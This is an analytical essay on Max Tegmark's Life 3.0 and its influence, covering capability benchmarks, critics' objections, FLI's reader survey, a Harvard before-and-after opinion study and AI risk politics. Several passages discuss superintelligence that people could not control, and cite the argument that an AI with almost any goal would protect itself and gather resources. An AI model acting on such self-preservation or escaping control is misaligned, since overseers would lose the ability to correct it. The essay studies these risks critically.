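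METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks behind these figures come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most paid work. METR also compares the models with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, rather than with an experienced employee, who would be quicker. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times Google's.

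Even with the evidence heavily discounted, a machine that learned mainly from human writing and pictures can do long stretches of skilled work, which Impett's sceptics did not expect. This is probably because people with bodies wrote the text. When a chemist writes down the result of an experiment, readers can learn it without repeating the experiment, and a model can learn from millions of such reports.

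Impett was closer to the truth about "interfering". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets a reward when they work. A model that runs its own code and sees it crash is acting on a world, if only a digital one. The same article reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task requires a body, but the answers to both can't be checked automatically, so a lack of feedback seems to have limited these models more than the lack of a body has. METR's tasks can't settle whether text is enough for physical skill, because none of them involves moving anything.

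### Is life just information?

John Wyatt, a British paediatrician who writes on Christian ethics, raised a related objection that doesn't depend on what machines can do. In his 2020 review, he complained that Tegmark sees life in purely mechanistic terms and treats software as precious and bodies as disposable. Wyatt called this a modern physicist's version of Platonism, the ancient view that ideas are more real than matter. He also asked how humans could be free to shape their goals, as Tegmark urges, in a universe that contains only physics.

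The charge of Platonism goes too far. In *Substrate-Independence*, a short essay for the website Edge, Tegmark (2017) compares computation to a wave, whose speed and frequency physicists can study without knowing what substance it travels through. But a sound wave still needs a medium, such as air or water, so the comparison treats the choice of material as unimportant without implying that matter is unreal or inferior. Impett's version of the complaint is better. He pointed out that the split between hardware and software belongs to present-day computers, and that Tegmark projects it onto biology. Learning French physically changes connections in the brain, so Life 2.0 already alters its hardware a little whenever it updates its software.

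Many philosophers hold that people are free when they act on their own reasons, even if physics determines those reasons. Tegmark's appeal to readers requires only this kind of freedom. Wyatt may well reject this answer, but the book's warning doesn't depend on it. A very capable machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous whether or not it was alive or free.

### Controls on something uncontrollable

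Publishers Weekly, a book trade magazine, reviewed *Life 3.0* in July 2017 and found it engrossing. But the reviewer thought the call for strong controls on AI "sits awkwardly" beside Tegmark's admission that controlling a godlike machine will be almost impossible.

Tegmark's two claims are mostly compatible because they concern different times. He doubts that people could control a superintelligence after building it, which gives him more reason to want controls beforehand. In passages that Hanson quotes, he writes that nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving AI that keeps human-friendly goals, "or even whether it's possible", and that people must solve the problem before they develop any superintelligence. He contrasts this with fire, which people learned to handle through repeated accidents. On the separate question of whether the policy is wise, Hanson wasn't convinced that technology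 in general needs more of this advance caution, and argued that excessive regulation had killed nuclear power.

If the problem might have no solution, "solve it first" could still mean never building the machine, a difficulty *Life 3.0* doesn't address directly. Tegmark has since come much closer to addressing it. In October 2026 he told Keating, the *Physics Today* reviewer, that AI companies were in effect creating a new species, and asked why people should agree to this at all if they would not remain in charge of the Earth afterwards. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026) reports the interview, in which he defines a species just as the book defines life.

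The idea of putting controls in place before the capability arrives has meanwhile spread to AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their proposal has the same structure as Tegmark's and the same weakness, because someone has to decide when the safeguards are good enough.

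### The website

Rose's last complaint was about publicity. Tegmark invites readers to continue the debate online, but Rose found the website "chockablock with promo material for the book". He doubted that self-promotion helped people understand what they faced any more than killer-robot films did. Keating was similarly irritated by the plugs for FLI.

The objection is fair, and it matters for the debate Tegmark wanted to start, though it has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous. People who reach a discussion through an author's publicity have mostly heard the author's side first, and some critics will never turn up. Penguin Random House also quotes Rose selectively. It includes his praise for Tegmark's "elegant and enlightening" explanation of thought, and even his remark that many computer scientists resist the idea of a runaway superintelligence, but leaves out "divorced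 from reality".

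## Did the book change public discussion of AI risk?

The publicity that irritated Rose and Keating found an audience. *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017) lists interviews about the book with the podcaster Sam Harris, the science journalist Ian Sample and two American radio programmes, *Science Friday* and *Think*. Tegmark also worked with the YouTube channel MinutePhysics on a short animation of the book's ideas, which had over 700,000 views by early 2018, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018). In April 2018 Tegmark gave a TED talk, and Lex Fridman, a researcher at MIT, launched a podcast with him as its first guest. Fridman named the episode after the book, though the transcript, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark*, begins with whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe.

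These are good numbers for a science book, but a view means only that somebody started a video. FLI's biggest success that year was *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film made with Russell about cheap killer drones rather than superintelligence. It drew around 60 million views, more than 80 times as many as the animation.

Audience figures and later citations of the book can't show whether anyone changed their mind. That requires measuring opinion before and after.

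### Who answered the reader survey?

In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) invited the public to answer the book's main questions on FLI's website. He asked when AI will outperform people at all intellectual tasks and whether that will be good. He also asked whether people want superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrives, and whether an AI helper should be conscious. Other questions covered what a future civilisation should strive for and whether life should spread into the cosmos. Finally, respondents chose among the book's twelve futures.

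The survey page gives results for the first 14,866 respondents. FLI wrote in its annual report that the survey "drew over 50,000 people" in 2017, but that figure probably counts visitors to the page, most of whom left without answering.

Neither number makes the answers representative of the public, because the respondents chose themselves. Suppose that a share s of the public wants superintelligence, and that people who want it are k times as likely as everyone else to take the survey. Then

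share of respondents who want it = (k × s) / (k × s + 1 − s)

If 30 percent of the public wants superintelligence and those people are three times as likely to answer the survey, about 56 percent of respondents will want it. Collecting ten times as many answers would not reduce this bias, because enthusiasts would still be more likely to answer. The bias could also go in the other direction, since people who worry about AI read books about it too.

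In *Find out where you Stand on Artificial Intelligence*, the technology blogger Frank Diana (2018) writes that he came across the Future of Life Institute (FLI) while reading *Life 3.0*, and then passes the survey on to his own readers. Those readers presumably shared his interests, so this kind of recruiting would have added more people who already cared about AI.

The presentation also caused problems. The page encourages people to order the book, and it shows earlier answers alongside the invitation to take part, so people could see what others thought before answering. For those who hadn't read the book, *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) sums up each future in about a sentence. The summary of the "benevolent dictator" future includes the detail that most people in it regard the AI's rule as a good thing, which is a favorable description of a dictatorship to give people who are about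 to vote on it.

A much smaller survey provides better evidence of public opinion. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, used the polling firm YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points. But even a perfect sample couldn't have shown how *Life 3.0* affected opinion unless the pollsters also knew who had read it and what those readers thought beforehand. Tegmark's survey couldn't show this either, because it recorded what people wanted at one moment, and he published it two weeks before the book went on sale.

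### An overview of other people's arguments

Later writers who mention *Life 3.0* tend to credit Bostrom with starting the debate and treat Tegmark's book as a guide to it. In the *Spectator* in 2019, Poole recommended *Life 3.0* "for an overview of the story so far", but wrote that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had "popularised the modern version of the problem". Poole had ranked the two books together in 2017, so he was not disparaging Tegmark.

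Kanta Dihal, who led a project on stories about AI at Cambridge, was less friendly to the whole genre. In her 2020 review of Russell's *Human Compatible* for Physics Today, she remembered *Life 3.0* mostly for the horrible things a superintelligence might do. Her main complaint was that too many people were writing about such dangers instead of more pressing problems, such as unjust algorithms. She agreed that a few brilliant people should think about superintelligence, but she stressed "a few".

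Philosophers writing in 2025 used the book much as Poole did. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) name Tegmark and Bostrom as scholars who have described the risks of superintelligence. But they call Bostrom's book "influential" and say only that Tegmark's discusses possible futures, from utopias to dystopias. They then set out the case for extinction risk step by step, including the point that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself and gather resources. For these steps they cite Bostrom, Russell and several others, but not Tegmark. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at FLI, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the omission.

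The book may still have persuaded individual readers. Its famous admirers are poor evidence of this, because Musk and Russell had agreed with Tegmark for years and Obama never said why he liked it. Diana, a more ordinary reader, is a more useful example because he learned from the book that an institute was working on these problems. Even a researcher who credited *Life 3.0* with a career in AI safety might have read it because they were already interested in the subject, and might have found the field anyway.

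### An evening at Harvard

One study measured opinion before and after an event about a book on AI risk, though not Tegmark's. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It argues that superintelligent AI would kill everybody. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

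Soares and Kestin wrote up the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed both surveys. In each survey, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. With each range counted at its midpoint, the average rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. Most people chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down, typically by about one range.

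The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row rests on two people who changed their answers, so it shows very little. The general pattern is more convincing. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not move further just because they started lower. However, Soares and Kestin asked about familiarity only after the event. People impressed by the talk might have decided that they had known less than they thought, which would exaggerate the pattern.

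The study has other weaknesses, several of which its authors acknowledge. It had no comparison group. People answered the second survey the same evening, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. Some may have felt they ought to give higher numbers after listening to Soares, although the answers were anonymous. Another 40 people took only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed for the second.

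The audience was also unusually concerned about AI risk. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When YouGov asked American voters about the same statement in July 2023, 70 percent agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates only about 40 percent did. The dates differ, but gaps this large are a good reason not to assume that any book's audience represents the public.

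The Harvard result suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade than people who already know the arguments, and Tegmark wanted to reach newcomers with *Life 3.0*. But the 12-point change can't simply be applied to the book's readers. Tegmark wrote a long book that describes twelve futures and endorses none of them, while Soares spent an hour in person defending a single alarming conclusion. The Harvard audience had also lived through several years of rapid AI progress that readers in 2017 had not seen.

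Even if it did, the direct effect on national opinion would be tiny. Suppose, very generously, that a million American adults read *Life 3.0*, that all of them were newcomers, and that each permanently raised their estimate of the risk by 12 points. There are about 260 million adults in the country, so the national average would rise by

12 × 1 million / 260 million ≈ 0.05 points

No poll could detect the book's effect on public discussion of AI risk. If it had one, it must have been indirect, through journalists, politicians or campaigners who then reached many more people.

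### From the margins into politics

In his 2017 review, Harari wrote that AI had "hardly registered on our political radar". That is no longer true. FLI's August 2017 newsletter, which Kumar put together, was mainly about killer robots and Tegmark's book. The issues from May to July 2026 covered an executive order on AI, President Trump's support for an AI "kill switch", an AI safety bill in Illinois, a criminal investigation of an AI company in Florida and a papal encyclical about AI. FLI picks news that suits its cause, but it had no comparable news to choose from in 2017.

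The timing makes it hard to credit *Life 3.0* with changing public discussion of AI risk. Specialists were already discussing superintelligence, the subject of Bostrom's 2014 book. In January 2017, seven months before Tegmark's book came out, FLI held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. The principles mention superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and existential risk, and over 1,200 AI researchers had signed them by early 2018. Many members of the public were uneasy too. In one of the oldest polls in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), 44 percent of Americans were worried about AI as an existential threat and 55 percent were not. But people can tell a pollster they are worried without ever raising the subject with a politician, so the question is mainly why the issue became urgent.

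The best explanation for the change in public discussion is that AI got much better and ordinary people could see it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, letting anyone with a web browser talk to a capable AI. Some critics say that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for this. They suggest more simply that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, and that faster development then made more people worry. They don't test this account with data, but it fits the order of events far better than one that starts with the publication of *Life 3.0* in 2017.

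The most visible warnings also came after ChatGPT. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. More than 33,700 people signed, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which describes them all as experts, although anybody could add their name. The letter drew attention to the risk, but it was a response to a particular model, so it wasn't a cause wholly separate from the progress of AI. Neither was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When it came out, readers had been hearing about powerful AI for almost three years, and the people who came to hear Soares already put the risk at about even odds.

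### Tegmark after the book

Tegmark's position hardened over these years. In 2017 he asked readers whether they wanted superintelligence and left the answer to them. On 22 October 2025, FLI published a statement against the race to build it (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*). The statement calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely (Futurism, *Steves Unite*). The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Obama's former national security adviser, Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

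This time FLI had better evidence of what the public wanted. Three days earlier it had released *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a national survey of 2,000 American adults. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, and Futurism reports that only 5 percent favoured developing it quickly without regulation. A campaigning organisation that commissions a poll to support its own statement may word the questions in its favour, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The sample is still far better than one made up of volunteers from a book's website.

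If *Life 3.0* had a wider effect, it was most likely through these campaigns. The book gave Tegmark a simple way to explain the problem and made him familiar to interviewers. Fridman, for example, invited him onto his podcast in 2018 to talk about *Life 3.0*, and again in 2023, when the podcast had a huge audience, to make the case for halting AI development.

Tegmark could already get attention without the book. More than 20,000 people had signed FLI's open letter on autonomous weapons in 2015, and the institute had Musk's money and Hawking's support by then. FLI spent about $2 million in 2017, roughly a quarter of it on outreach and education. Its later growth came partly from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who gave it cryptocurrency worth some $665 million in 2021. With that much money and a public already alarmed by ChatGPT, FLI could probably have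 run much the same campaigns even if Tegmark had never written *Life 3.0*.
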